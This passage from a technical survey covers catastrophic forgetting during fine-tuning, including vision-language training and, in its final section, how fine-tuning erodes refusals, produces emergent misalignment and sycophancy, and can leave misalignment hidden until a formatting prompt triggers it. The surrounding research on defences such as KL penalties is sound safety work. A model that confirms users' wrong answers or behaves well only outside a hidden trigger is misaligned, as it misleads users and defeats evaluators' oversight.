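Like a KL penalty towards the starting model, a penalty on weight changes has no effect on the first training step. A smaller learning rate limits the early steps, but keeping it low throughout training also limits learning, as the fictitious-authors experiment showed.

FINCH, the method of Prashant and colleagues, changes the learning rate as the loss changes. They prove that one training step at learning rate η, on a batch with average loss L, raises the loss on old tasks by at most

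C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof has two parts. A step moves the weights by η times the length of the gradient, and the old predictions can change only in proportion to that movement (plus a smaller squared term). The gradient comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and the label, and Pinsker's inequality limits the length of that difference to √(2L).

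To keep the main term constant, they divide a base learning rate by √L, where L is a running average of the loss, and cap the result at a fixed maximum. If L falls from 4 to 0.04, the learning rate rises tenfold, unless it reaches the maximum first. Within each batch, hard tokens still count fully towards the gradient, unlike in methods that give them less weight.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the fictitious authors, then the average change on four general benchmarks.

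| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 83.5 / −5.4 | 82.8 / −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

Over these two models and three tasks (the authors, chemistry and instructions in Galician), the benchmark losses total 61.9 points with SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points with SFT and by 2.6 with FINCH. The L2 penalty did better here than in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, preventing 44% of the forgetting on Qwen without reducing accuracy, even though the researchers tried only one strength.

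The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. The difference between two probability vectors has length at most √2, so the bound √(2L) adds nothing for losses above 1, but FINCH reduces the learning rate most at those losses. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. A batch with large gradients therefore doesn't produce a proportionally large step.

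That rescaling may also explain why capping the gradient's length did little to reduce forgetting. A cap at a hundredth of the usual limit reduced Qwen's forgetting only from 9.6 to 8.3 points, and tighter caps mostly prevented learning. FINCH may work mainly because it starts slowly and speeds up later. Comparing it with a fixed schedule of the same shape would test this, since the standard schedule in these experiments reached its full rate after only 5% of training.

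## Adding vision to a language model: soft targets, LoRA and rehearsal

To build a model that can discuss images, developers usually fine-tune a finished language model on pictures with questions and answers. The model can lose some of its ability with plain text as a result. In an extreme case, the 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E, Google's model for controlling robots, lost 87% of its score on language-generation tasks, while the 562-billion-parameter version lost only 4%.

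### How LLaVA joins images to text

LLaVA 1.5 is a widely used recipe for this kind of model. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, and a small connecting network maps each vector into the form that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes these vectors the same way it processes text.

Training has two stages. In the first, only the connecting network learns, by predicting captions, so the language model's text ability can't change. In the second, the language model trains too, on about 665,000 examples. Most of these are requests for short answers about an image, and only about 41,000 (6%) are conversations without an image. This stage damages the model's text ability because each update changes weights that the model also needs for text. Keeping the language model frozen would avoid the damage, but models built that way have done worse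 on visual tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues, in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, measured the loss in nine language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice tests and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Five models got worse overall and four improved slightly. On average, the models lost 5.3 points on LAMBADA and nothing on the multiple-choice tests. Joshi and colleagues found the same difference between multiple-choice tests and tests that require writing.

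The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models resist this forgetting, but their evidence is weak. The ordinary Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters fell from 49.0% to 40.9% on LAMBADA, while its instruction-tuned version rose from 33.8% to 34.8%. Instruction tuning had already lowered that version's score by 15 points, so it had less to lose, and it still finished below the ordinary model. With LLaMA 2, the instruction-tuned version lost two points on LAMBADA and the ordinary one lost none.

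### "Soft targets" that consult no model

Srivastava and colleagues then tried several remedies on Pythia 160M, the smallest model. One, which they call "soft targets", is label smoothing with a target probability of 0.99 for the label, so its result is not evidence about distillation from the anchor.

The name comes from a method that did use a model's predictions. Harun and Kanan (2023) studied image classifiers in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*. A classifier's accuracy on old classes often drops sharply when training on new ones begins, then partly recovers. For each class, they kept a running average of the network's predictions, set the value for the correct class to 1, rescaled the result and used it as the target. A language model has no short list of classes to average over, so Srivastava and colleagues replaced the averages with uniform smoothing. They also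 adapted the full method, SGM, into mSGM, which combines label smoothing with LoRA.

The next table shows the results for Pythia 160M. The researchers summarise accuracy with the harmonic mean (the number of tests divided by the sum of 1/accuracy), which gives the lowest scores the most influence. The table also includes the ordinary mean of the same four image tests. The language loss is the fall in the harmonic mean of the text tests from its starting value of 32.61.

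| Method | Image tests, harmonic mean | Image tests, ordinary mean | Language loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.29 | 14.7 | 7.83 |
| LoRA | 2.42 | 12.4 | 1.69 |
| mSGM | 3.36 | 12.5 | 2.68 |
| Label smoothing | 10.57 | 17.8 | 2.83 |

Label smoothing raises the ordinary mean of accuracy on images by only a fifth, although accuracy appears to double. Most of the gap between these two figures comes from two tests of reading text in images, where all the models did very badly. On one of them, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 6.9%, or from about 25 correct answers to 71 out of 1,024.

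The researchers credit label smoothing with the least language loss, although by their own figures LoRA and mSGM both lost less. Smoothing did better only on text generation. On three generation tests, plain fine-tuning lost between 40% and 64% of the original score, and smoothing lost the least in almost every case. Smoothing may help by limiting overconfidence. Ordinary training raises the label's logit as long as its probability is below 1, but smoothing lowers the logit once the probability passes 0.99. This keeps training on hundreds of thousands of short answers from pushing the probabilities of the alternatives to zero.

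The settings mattered as much as the method. The table below varies the share of probability taken from the label.

| Share taken from the label | Image tests, harmonic mean | Language loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.29 | 7.83 |
| 0.001 | 3.49 | 4.97 |
| 0.01 | 10.57 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.67 |

Language loss falls steadily as smoothing increases, so that effect is probably real. Image accuracy varies erratically, which looks more like variation between runs. LoRA was even more sensitive to its settings. Among those that allowed it to learn anything about images, language loss ranged from 1.69 to 11.64 points, so LoRA sometimes forgot more than plain fine-tuning. The LoRA version in the main table used half the full rank. For a square matrix, A and B then contain as many weights as the matrix itself, so LoRA's better retention can't come from training fewer weights.

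Srivastava and colleagues tested label smoothing on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At that size, it kept about 8 points more than plain fine-tuning on LAMBADA and 2 points more on the multiple-choice tests, with nearly the same accuracy on images. They did not run LoRA on the larger models in this setting, so it can be compared with smoothing only on the smallest one.

### Learning the tasks one after another

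The ranking changed when the researchers split the LLaVA data into four stages and trained Pythia 410M on them in order. The table's four middle columns give the language loss after each stage, relative to the original model. The last column gives the harmonic mean over all the image tests after the last stage. Rehearsal replayed 1% of the examples from each earlier stage, but no pretraining text.

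| Method | Conversations | Image questions | Text in images | Image regions | Image tests at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.58 | 12.21 | 4.95 | 7.70 | 0.48 |
| Label smoothing | 0.81 | 14.67 | 5.41 | 10.90 | 0.31 |
| LoRA | 1.38 | 1.23 | 2.50 | 4.36 | 9.59 |
| mSGM | 1.11 | 1.57 | 1.40 | 6.32 | 0.32 |
| Rehearsal | 0.58 | 10.90 | 7.41 | 7.65 | 3.55 |
| mSGM with rehearsal | 1.11 | 0.73 | 2.25 | 2.77 | 10.21 |

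Label smoothing lost more language ability than plain fine-tuning at every stage, although the researchers write that all the methods reduced forgetting. LoRA did much better, and mSGM with rehearsal did best after the final stage. Rehearsal alone hardly helped. Bethune and colleagues found that 1% of old text can be enough, but they replayed text from the model's pretraining, so the two results don't conflict.

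The order of the data may explain the reversal. The ordinary LLaVA recipe spreads text conversations throughout training, where they work as a form of replay. The staged version puts them all first, followed by three stages without them. Label smoothing stops the model from becoming completely certain of a new answer style, but it doesn't oppose the change in style itself. LoRA restricts the weight change in every stage, whatever the data. The researchers had also chosen the amount of smoothing using a smaller model and mixed data, which it may have suited better.

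An unstable run could also explain much of the result. Right after training on image questions, the model with label smoothing answered 0.4% of them correctly. After the next stage, which taught it to read text in images, it answered 35.6% correctly. It had probably already learned to answer image questions after the first stage, but gave its answers in a form the test did not accept.

The final column also exaggerates the differences. Plain fine-tuning scores 0.48 because the model got none of the image-region questions right, but it answered 46.8% of general image questions correctly. The model trained using mSGM with rehearsal got 4.3% of the image-region questions and 39.7% of the general ones right.

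In two other task orders, mSGM with rehearsal again retained language better than plain fine-tuning, losing 4.7 and 5.1 points by the end compared with 26.6 and 18.2. But both methods scored below 0.5 on the image tests in those orders, so the good image result in the table depends on the order of the tasks.

These results are weak evidence about the models people use today. A small model that scores near chance on some tests has little ability to lose on them. Even the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia scored only 27.5% on the harder science test, where most questions have four options. The plain recipe didn't lower the overall language average for either version of LLaMA 2 at seven billion parameters. A larger model might still lose abilities that these tests don't cover, such as following long instructions.

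### Distillation in models that can see

Distillation from the original language model is harder here because that model was never trained on images and can't predict much from them. *LinguDistill* (2026) addresses this by giving the frozen original access to the keys and values that the vision-language model computes in each attention layer. Attention uses these vectors to draw information from earlier tokens, including the image. The method applies distillation only to data that are mostly about language, so the model can learn document reading in the ordinary way. It recovered the lost language and knowledge scores, while performance on visual tasks stayed close to that of standard fine-tuning.

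The difficulty disappears if the starting model can already handle images. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, taught such models to identify birds, count objects, answer questions about medical images, read text in photographs and tell the time from clocks. After teaching each skill, they tested the models on eight other benchmarks, which cover diagrams, charts, documents and general questions about images. These tests therefore measured the loss of visual abilities rather than text ability.

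For distillation they used Learning without Forgetting, which one of them, Hoiem, had co-invented. The anchor was the checkpoint saved before training on the current skill. They computed the penalty only on the new skill's data, with a weight of 1 and a temperature of 2. The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision, which has about eight billion parameters, after it learned the five skills in the order above. The first column averages each skill's accuracy immediately after the model learned it.

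| Weights trained and protection | New skills, when learned | New skills, at the end | Other benchmarks, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9 | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| Whole language model | 75.1 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| MLP layers | 75.9 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| MLP layers, with distillation | 73.4 | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| MLP layers, with weight averaging | 72.1 | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| LoRA on the MLP layers | 63.9 | 60.8 | 72.2 |
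| Attention layers | 68.2 | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| MLP input matrices | 75.2 | 73.4 | 76.2 |

Distillation prevented most of the forgetting caused by MLP training but lowered accuracy on the new skills by an average of 2.5 points. Accuracy fell most on clocks (6.2 points) and hardly changed on birds and text in images. Weight averaging did almost as well with a mix of 30% fine-tuned and 70% original weights, the best of five mixtures tried. Training only the MLP input matrices worked better than either method. The model learned nearly as much as with full MLP training and forgot almost nothing, without needing an anchor. Distillation also slowed training from 1.44 to 0.81 examples per second, a larger slowdown than in the text experiments.

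LoRA had the worst result, mainly because it scored only 33.7% on clocks, compared with 74.0% for ordinary MLP training. Zhu and colleagues give one learning rate, 0.000005, for training the language model in this experiment. If they used it for LoRA too, it was probably much too low, since LoRA's best rate in the Thinking Machines Lab experiments was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. But LoRA also lost slightly more on the other benchmarks than ordinary MLP training did, so slow learning alone does not explain its poor result.

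The comparison in the table used a fairly mild task order. Averaged over three orders, training the whole language model lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 23.3 points, compared with 9.5 in the table. Training the MLPs lowered them by 15.7 points, training only the MLP input matrices by 2.1, and training the attention layers by 0.6. Zhu and colleagues did not test distillation, LoRA or weight averaging in the harsher orders.

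Selective training also worked on two other model families, although less consistently. On Qwen2.5-VL, training only the attention layers taught the model almost as much as training the whole language model, and slightly improved its scores on the other benchmarks. On LLaVA-NeXT, those scores fell by 7.7 points when only the attention layers were trained, compared with 35.9 points when the whole language model was.

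Attention-only training raised accuracy at reading clocks from 1% to 53% here, although it had taught almost no new facts in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. Telling the time probably depends more on combining details of an image than on storing new facts.

### Lost skills that came back

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the forgetting to a shift in what the models tend to output. They tested this with captions, since a model that has learned to count might start counting things when someone asks it to describe a picture. Each model wrote captions for the same 100 images. At every token, the researchers took the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three". They averaged these probabilities over each caption and then over all the images:

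number bias = average over images and tokens of max p(v | image, caption so far)

where the maximum is over the number tokens v. Training the MLP layers on counting raised the bias sharply, and the model wrote captions such as "There are 2 photos in the photo." It still recognised the objects but had turned the description into a count. The bias stayed near its original level when the researchers trained only the attention layers, and it changed little when they added distillation to MLP training.

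Across checkpoints and methods, models with more number bias did worse on the other benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84). As with KL and forgetting, the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other. A better test came from the network's structure. An MLP layer computes

W_down(φ(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_up))

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The two input matrices, W_gate and W_up, detect patterns, and W_down adds the result to the running representation from which the model predicts the next token. Zhu and colleagues predicted that freezing W_down would reduce the shift in outputs and therefore the forgetting, and it did both. Freezing the last five layers, where most of the shift arose, also prevented much of the forgetting, while the model learned about as well as before.

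Lost skills returned without any replay. When the researchers trained all of LLaVA-OneVision, its average on the other benchmarks fell from 76.5% to 62.7% after training on counting, then rose to 73.9% after training on medical images. The changes were far larger on Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows its accuracy as the researchers trained the whole language model on one skill after another.

| After training on | Bird species | SeedBench (general image questions) |
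|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4 | 74.1 |
| Birds | 93.8 | 71.7 |
| Counting | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medical images | 64.4 | 21.9 |
| Text in images | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Clocks | 91.5 | 51.8 |

Both tests are multiple choice, so a model that had lost the knowledge would still get some answers right by guessing. A score of zero suggests the model had stopped answering with a letter. Its knowledge of birds was almost fully intact four stages later. But its SeedBench score never fully recovered, and some of that loss may be real forgetting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each new task adds a smaller bias of its own.

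Distillation reduced this kind of forgetting but did not eliminate it. After training on counting, accuracy on a test of real-world scenes fell from 67.8% to 59.6% with distillation and from 68.0% to 53.7% without it. Both scores had fully recovered two stages later, but the score without distillation fell again, to 62.1%, after training on clocks.

### A smaller learning rate and more varied data

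Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, argue that much simpler measures are enough. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to choose the right label for a photograph from four options, then tested it on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

| Weights trained and learning rate | New task (%) | Familiar question, new images | New questions, new images |
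|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.00001 | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model, 0.000001 | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| LoRA, 0.0001 | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder, 0.000001 | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |

The last two columns show changes in percentage points. (The paper labels the third column as new questions about familiar images, but its numbers match those elsewhere for the familiar question and new images.) Dividing the learning rate by ten removed nearly all the forgetting and lowered the score on the new task by only 0.19 points. A low rate also worked on subjects on which the model initially did poorly. Accuracy on microscope images of blood cells rose from 18% to 84%, while general performance fell by less than a point.

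The low rate did not help with new questions about familiar images. On a test of facts about the objects in photographs, such as an animal's habitat, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 43.0%. To find out why, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object. Accuracy on these altered questions was 42.1% before fine-tuning and 5.6% after it, because the model had learned to pick the object's name whatever the question.

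Mixing in other training data largely fixed this. Another classification task helped only a little, questions about text in images helped more, and LLaVA's broad instruction data helped most. The best result came when general data made up half of the training examples, although the researchers describe the remedy as a small amount of such data. With the half-and-half mix, accuracy on the original task fell by about one point.

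They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance in turn. With a low learning rate and no replay, accuracy on remote sensing was still 79.1% at the end. Training a new LoRA adapter for each subject and merging it into the model gave 77.2%, whereas a LoRA baseline from the benchmark's creators ended at 26.8%. The gap between the two LoRA results is larger than most differences between methods in this section.

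### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Starting model | Abilities that might be lost | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Text only, mainly 160 and 410 million parameters | Text | Label smoothing on mixed data; LoRA with smoothing and rehearsal in sequence |
| Zhu and colleagues | Can see, 7–8 billion | Questions about images | Training only attention layers or MLP input matrices |
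| Li and colleagues | Can see, 3–7 billion | Multiple-choice questions about images | Low learning rate or LoRA, with varied data |

Srivastava and colleagues gave their models a new kind of input, while the other two groups refined an existing ability. The Srivastava models were also much smaller, so they had less capacity to hold both old and new skills.

The learning rate may explain the main disagreement between the other two groups. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL at 0.00002, twice the rate that caused severe forgetting in Li and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues used batches four times as large, which makes a higher rate safer, but a lower rate might still have prevented much of the collapse after training on counting. Distillation and selective training would then have had less damage to prevent. Zhu and colleagues did not compare learning rates, and Li and colleagues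 did not test distillation.

The answer format made forgetting easier to avoid in Li and colleagues' main experiments. The model answered with a single letter in training and in every test, so it did not learn a conflicting format. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training on counting did the most damage because the model learned to answer with numbers. Li and colleagues trained on open-ended answers in only one experiment, which used medical images, and a low learning rate still kept the drops in accuracy small. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 45.0% on a broad university-level test and from 75.2% to 74.2% on a second general test.

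## Keeping safe behaviour through fine-tuning

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and correct users who are wrong. Later fine-tuning can damage these behaviours, as well as skills such as solving equations or reading charts, even if the new data are harmless. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary tasks and then sent them 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests, but this rose to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries and 15.4% after training on database queries. A Gemma model of similar size stayed below 3% in both cases.

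Refusals are easy to lose because they depend on the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the answers of the base model, which has no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate to 87.9% and changed its predictions most at the start of the answer.

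### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model misbehave outside that task, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly on questions unrelated to programming. Such models have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice.

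The effect varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) rarely found it in four model families after training on insecure code, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in all four large models it tested. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger. For *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of harmful data. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1% to 4.0% after training on insecure code and to 25.3% after training on bad legal advice.

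This counts as forgetting under the earlier definition, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats it as an erosion of earlier safety training. But overwriting alone explains little of it. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on secure code raised the misaligned share to 1.3%, a rise about a third as large as that from insecure code, and good legal advice raised it only to 0.3%. A model that had merely lost its refusals would comply with harmful requests, but it wouldn't volunteer harmful advice in response to innocent questions. The model seems to have learned something new from the bad examples and applied it too widely.

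Whether fine-tuning causes misalignment also depends on the apparent intention behind the examples. Betley's first paper on the effect, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the same insecure code did not cause misalignment when the user requested it for a security class. A KL penalty can oppose both overwriting and unwanted generalisation because it penalises changes in the model's outputs whatever their cause.

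### Bad medical advice and 300 good examples

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested how well different methods prevent this damage with very little alignment data. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions while answering everything else as before. This goal stands in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others, such as a little power-seeking in a model that manages workers. Their alignment data was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers, which did not cover all the contexts where misalignment appeared.

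| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the alignment examples to the training data, in some runs with extra weight (up-weighting) |
| KL penalty | Penalises divergence from the original model's predictions on the alignment examples |
| Representation matching | Penalises changes to the model's internal vectors on those examples, at every layer |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient |
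| Preference training (DPO) | Trains the model to prefer an aligned answer to a misaligned one |
| Safe LoRA | Alters the LoRA correction using the difference between the chat model and its base model |
| O-LoRA | Trains separate LoRA adapters for alignment and the task, and penalises overlap between them |

Gradient projection replaces the task gradient g with

g′ = g − (g·a/‖a‖²)a

where a is the gradient on the alignment examples. If g is (3, 1) and a is (1, 0), the model trains on (0, 1). A small plain gradient step along g′ leaves the loss on those examples unchanged, but says nothing about other examples.

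*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares each LoRA correction ΔW after training with CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and V is the aligned model's weight matrix minus the base model's. If the two point in sufficiently different directions, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. The method needs no alignment examples, and Hsu and colleagues report that it kept Llama-2-7B-Chat about as safe as the original even after training on purely harmful data. However, C isn't a true projection, because halving V also halves CΔW. Where safety training changed a matrix very little, CΔW therefore retains almost none of the new learning.

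*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced O-LoRA for learning tasks in sequence. O-LoRA freezes the earlier adapters and adds a penalty, which *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) writes as ‖B₁ᵀB₂‖². Here B₁ and B₂ are the output matrices of the old and new adapters, and the penalty is zero when every column of B₁ is at right angles to every column of B₂.

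Azarbal and colleagues varied the strength of the methods and plotted misalignment on medical questions, which counts as success here, against alignment on general ones. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. They counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned because the original model never scored lower than that.

No method avoided the trade-off between general alignment and learning the medical behaviour. Plain mixing slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the alignment examples more weight raised it, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and longer training with the penalty improved its results further. DPO needs a misaligned answer to pair with each aligned one. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods shown, and O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of the plots. One likely reason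 is that O-LoRA protects what the alignment adapter learned from 300 examples, while most of the model's safe behaviour is in its original weights. Results varied little between runs. Another group independently found that a KL penalty beat mixing on the same medical data.

### Sycophancy from arithmetic

In the second experiment, the new skill was meant to generalise beyond the training examples. The researchers trained a Gemma model with two billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so no example showed the model disagreeing with the user.

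Training improved the model's arithmetic, including its handling of remainders, although the data contained no explicit mention of them. It also made the model sycophantic, so that it confirmed users' wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. This happened most with mathematics, but also with capital cities and medical advice. In the alignment examples, an assistant corrected false claims about capital cities.

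Gradient projection had the best result, and the KL penalty and representation matching also looked promising. But the ranking is uncertain because, with six training seeds, the 95% confidence intervals were wide even for plain fine-tuning. Safe LoRA did poorly. The researchers suspect that the difference between a chat model and its base model captures refusals but not resistance to flattery, since chat training probably makes models more sycophantic.

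### Protection near the alignment examples

The choice of alignment examples mattered as much as the method. Corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic, but corrections about more distant topics did not.

Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy experiment. They taught the Gemma model to name a colour from a point's position and a trigger word, which came from one of seven categories, including foods, animals, positive and negative emotions, and random strings. After the model had learned the rule perfectly, they reversed the colours for positive emotions alone, and accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

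Adding a single word from another category usually taught the model that word and little else. With five words, accuracy began to recover in categories that the extra data left out. Random strings recovered most easily and negative emotions least easily, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' earlier finding that new facts most damage old facts about similar names. But the toy experiment used only mixing, so it can't show how far a KL penalty's protection would reach.

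Mixing can also hide misalignment from the usual tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. They found the same problem in models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. They did not test KL penalties, but a penalty computed only on ordinary conversations could leave the same hidden misalignment.

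### Is a KL penalty just more data?

A reader of *Selective Generalization* asked why the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. The reader argued that if the original model had written the alignment answers, a KL penalty on them should amount to giving those examples more weight. The sampling identity derived earlier supports this on average.

Azarbal and colleagues replied that the original model had not written the answers. Mixing therefore taught the model the habits of that dataset, while the KL penalty kept its predictions close to its earlier ones on the same text. They also admitted that some of the preferred answers in the dataset were better than the answers they were paired with but still not well aligned. They agreed that the test was worth repeating with answers from the original model.

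Kaczér and colleagues ran something close to that test. They mixed general examples into their harmful data at a rate of 5%, or about 270 examples. When the harmful data was bad medical advice, this cut misaligned answers from 19.8% to 4.4% with the dataset's own answers and to 4.9% with answers from the original model. So mixing worked fairly well with a similar number of examples, and the source of the answers made little difference. This suggests that mixing failed in *Selective Generalization* largely because the alignment examples were poor and too narrow. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results when they mixed in a more varied safety dataset. A KL penalty may therefore be especially useful when the available examples are poor.

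### What the penalty costs

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty directly to the harmful training data, so it needed no alignment examples. The table averages their results over insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The last column shows how much of the narrow bad behaviour the model learned, which tests whether the defence also blocks intended learning.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions (%) | Incoherent, general questions (%) | Misaligned, trained domain (%) |
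|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| SFT | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on internal representations | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Steering with an "evil" vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Prompting the model to be evil | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random general examples, 5% | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected general examples, 5% | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

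The two "evil" methods supply the bad trait from outside during training, so that the weights need to change less to produce it, and remove that outside source afterwards. The last method selects examples on which deliberately misaligned models have a much higher loss than an aligned one. It leaves out refusals because they had made the model's answers less coherent. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that models trained on too much safety data also began to refuse harmless requests.

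The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the emergent misalignment and kept answers coherent, but the model learned only about half as much of the narrow behaviour. Selected examples did better overall on this model. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the KL penalty left less general misalignment than selected examples did (2.8% against 4.5%), but the model again learned much less of the narrow behaviour. Each score in these comparisons comes from a single run.

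The KL penalty interfered with some legitimate tasks more than others. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. SFT reached 30–38% on the three altered versions, but with the KL penalty the model scored no higher than before training. A penalty weight of 0.1 shouldn't make such answers impossible to learn, because at convergence the label would still be the most likely token unless the original model had given it a probability below about two in a billion. The penalty may have slowed learning too much for the model to learn the task in a single epoch.

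The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the original model could hardly handle. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% with SFT. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a penalty weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, and a weight of 1 lowered it to 61.3%, below the 66.3% the model scored before training.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies unwanted traits that a student model picks up from a teacher's outputs. A sweep in the paper shows that the trade-off can be steep.

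| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29.6 | 99.9 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.3 | 99.2 |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.1 | 96.4 |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9 | 91.1 |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6 | 87.6 |
| Targeted penalty on the trait | 6.5 | 99.9 |

The targeted penalty acts only when an internal measure of the trait moves outside a range around its original value. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) also achieved a better trade-off than a KL penalty gave, by limiting a few internal features linked to misalignment. Their method removed 93% of the misalignment across six kinds of harmful data, with a 4% loss in the trained domain, although misalignment returned during very long training. Unlike a KL penalty, targeted methods require someone to identify the unwanted trait in advance.

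Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Inoculation Adapters*. They argue that a KL penalty looks good in experiments like the medical advice one because the desired behaviour is narrow, so limiting all generalisation counts as success. Their nine tests instead paired an unwanted trait with a desired one that should also spread, such as answering in French. The KL penalty did worst overall of the four existing defences they compared, even with the best of three weights for each test. They tried weights only up to 0.1, and the confidence intervals were wide. The objection is still strong, because most people who fine-tune a model want what it learns to carry over to new situations.

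The penalty can also use prompts that the model should refuse. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied dark experience replay to harmful prompts paired with refusals, with the original model's logits as targets. Across three tasks and three model families, this preserved safety better than elastic weight consolidation, model merging or a form of gradient projection, without harming performance on the new task.

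### Protecting the first few tokens

Since refusals depend so heavily on the first tokens, Qi and colleagues limited changes mainly there. Their loss multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient on each label by

w = 2/(1 + (q/p)^β)

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to the label. At the start q equals p, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has raised a label's probability tenfold, w is 0.02 at a β of 2 but still 0.89 at a β of 0.1. Unlike a KL penalty, this never pulls the model back. It only weakens further movement in the same direction.

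The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training data | Harmful answers, SFT / constrained (%) | Task score, before / SFT / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 / 4.6 | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 / 3.2 | 25.5 / 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 / 3.2 | 14.9 / 99.1 / 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 / 2.0 | 25.5 / 41.7 / 37.4 |

The constraint barely reduced performance on summaries and queries. On mathematics it removed about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning, even though plain SFT on that task had hardly harmed safety. But Gemma learned mathematics equally well with or without the constraint.

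*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* instead protects the 50 vocabulary tokens for which a chat model's confidence differs most from its base model's when answering harmful questions.

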